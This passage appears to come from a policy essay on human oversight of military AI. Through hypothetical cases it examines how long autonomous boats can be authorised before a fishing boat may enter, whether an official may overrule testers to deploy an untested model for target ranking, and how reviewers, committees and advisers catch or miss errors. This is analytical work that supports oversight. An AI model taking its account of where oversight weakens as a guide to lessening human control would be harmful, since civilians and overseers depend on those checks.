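The secretary knows a good deal about the square of sea when she authorises the boats. Aircraft searched it that morning and found no civilian vessels. This knowledge goes out of date. Suppose, for illustration, that fishing boats enter the area at random, once every six hours on average. The chance that at least one enters is 1 − e^(−t/6), where *t* is the number of hours:

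| Length of the authorisation | Chance that at least one fishing boat enters |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 15 per cent |
| 6 hours | 63 per cent |
| 24 hours | 98 per cent |

The uncrewed boats might recognise a fishing boat and leave it alone. But the civilians' safety then depends on how well the uncrewed boats classify vessels, so the secretary needs good test results as well as a clear patch of sea. Enemy speedboats and small fishing boats can look alike, and nobody may have tested the uncrewed boats in this region.

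Her control also weakens over time, because she can call off the operation at any moment but will be in other meetings and won't know when to. A nearby commander who watched the area on radar and could recall the boats would fix this. The secretary would set the boundary, the time limit and the conditions for stopping, and the commander would see whether any of those conditions had arisen. Her decision would then meet the conditions for oversight, and she could reasonably allow six hours. Without such a commander, one hour might be defensible in an empty sea, but six hours is too long.

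The limits on time and area in Directive 3000.09 would keep the boats from chasing a target out of the square, but they wouldn't protect a fishing boat that had entered the square.

### Overruling the testers

Whether the fifth decision meets the conditions for oversight depends on what the testers told the defence secretary. Suppose they ran the model on 500 old cases, found that it ranked a protected building among its top targets in 20 of them, and advised her that this was too many. She knows the risk, and may be right to order the model into service anyway if she does so because the analysts it would help are exhausted and making mistakes in 40 cases out of 500. How much risk to accept is her decision, even if she has worse reasons and may be wrong.

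Now suppose the testers advised against the new role because they had never tested the model in it. She knows that the model writes good summaries, but that is little evidence of whether it can rank targets. Nobody knows how often it would fail, so she has no measured risk to accept. She therefore fails the knowledge condition, however conscientious she is. Before deciding, she could have the model rank targets alongside human analysts for a month, with nobody acting on its rankings.

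Little in current US policy would force her to wait, since software that only ranks targets doesn't need senior review. Recent policy also encourages officials to reuse evidence. For counter-drone systems, they must use test results from other parts of the government to speed up approvals for commanders who face the same threat, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. This avoids needless retesting when the use is the same, but it would be a mistake to treat a model's record in summarising as evidence of how well it would perform at targeting.

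Testers may also find it harder to give such advice. The National Law Review predicts that the Pentagon's office for uncrewed systems will handle both technology development and developmental testing, and that a joint task force will handle operational testing, training and deployment. An officer in that task force who advised against a system would be opposing something colleagues were about to deploy.

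### A different person in the job

Each row below changes one fact about the case and keeps the rest the same, which helps to show what causes the failures.

| Change | Effect on the verdicts |
|---|---|
| A career official with the same knowledge replaces the secretary | None |
| A machine-learning engineer replaces her | The model's new role might pass |
| A general replaces her | None, though the rules of engagement may be better |
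| A committee of three replaces her | None, if all three read the same papers |
| The software recommends 100 targets a day, not 1,000 | The rules pass with far fewer reviewers |
| The commander nearby makes the decision about the boats | The boats pass |
| She loses her independent advisers | The munition and the rules now fail |

The engineer would do better mainly at the fifth decision. She could read the raw test data, design a quick trial and perhaps discover that the testers had been too cautious. Without doing that work, she would be guessing too if she overruled them. With the warehouse, she might suspect sooner that the images were old, but she couldn't tell from Washington that families were sleeping inside. Her training also wouldn't help her judge whether 1,000 strikes a day will end a war.

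A general probably knows how tired a targeting staff gets by the third night, and so may write more realistic rules. But a general in the secretary's office would be just as far from the warehouse and the boats.

The committee looks more promising. If any member can stop a strike, and each of the three independently catches a fifth of the errors, about 51 of the 100 wrong recommendations would get past them all (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), compared with 80 for a single reviewer. But each member would have to review every target, and all three would see the same undated pictures. If they all miss the same errors, 80 remain. A committee helps when its members have different information, as a tester, a lawyer and someone who has spoken to people in the town would. A committee also makes it less clear who should have caught a mistake. Sterz and colleagues define responsibility for individuals, though they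 think the definition could be adapted to groups.

Workload matters in the campaign case, because at 100 targets a day even a single reviewer would have over 14 minutes for each. It makes no difference in the warehouse case, where the secretary already had an hour. Distance is the problem there and in the boat case, because a person on the spot could see the useful fact. Being closer helps only if that person sees more than the software did, so an officer in a nearby tent who looks at the same pictures is no better off than the secretary.

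The secretary's lack of technical knowledge changes the outcome only in her dispute with the testers, and a month's trial would make up for it there. Losing her advisers does more harm. Without them, she hears from the munition's manufacturer that it has a 99 per cent success rate, but not about the airports, so she fields it without the 50-kilometre ban. Nobody tells her that officers have 86 seconds per target, so she believes that her rules are working. In both cases she is as conscientious as before and has no reason to suspect a problem.

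Political appointment does not change any of the verdicts by itself, as the career official's case shows, but it can affect the secretary's intentions. Suppose she has promised the president that the model will be ranking targets by spring. She has a reason to treat the testers' doubts as excuses, and the president can dismiss her if she misses the date. An engineer who had built the model, or a general who wanted a larger command, could have a similar conflict of interest. But the secretary can also replace the testers or cut their staff. If she does so because their advice is inconvenient, she will lose the knowledge that let her meet the conditions in the munition and rules-of-engagement decisions, and the reports she receives will probably look better.
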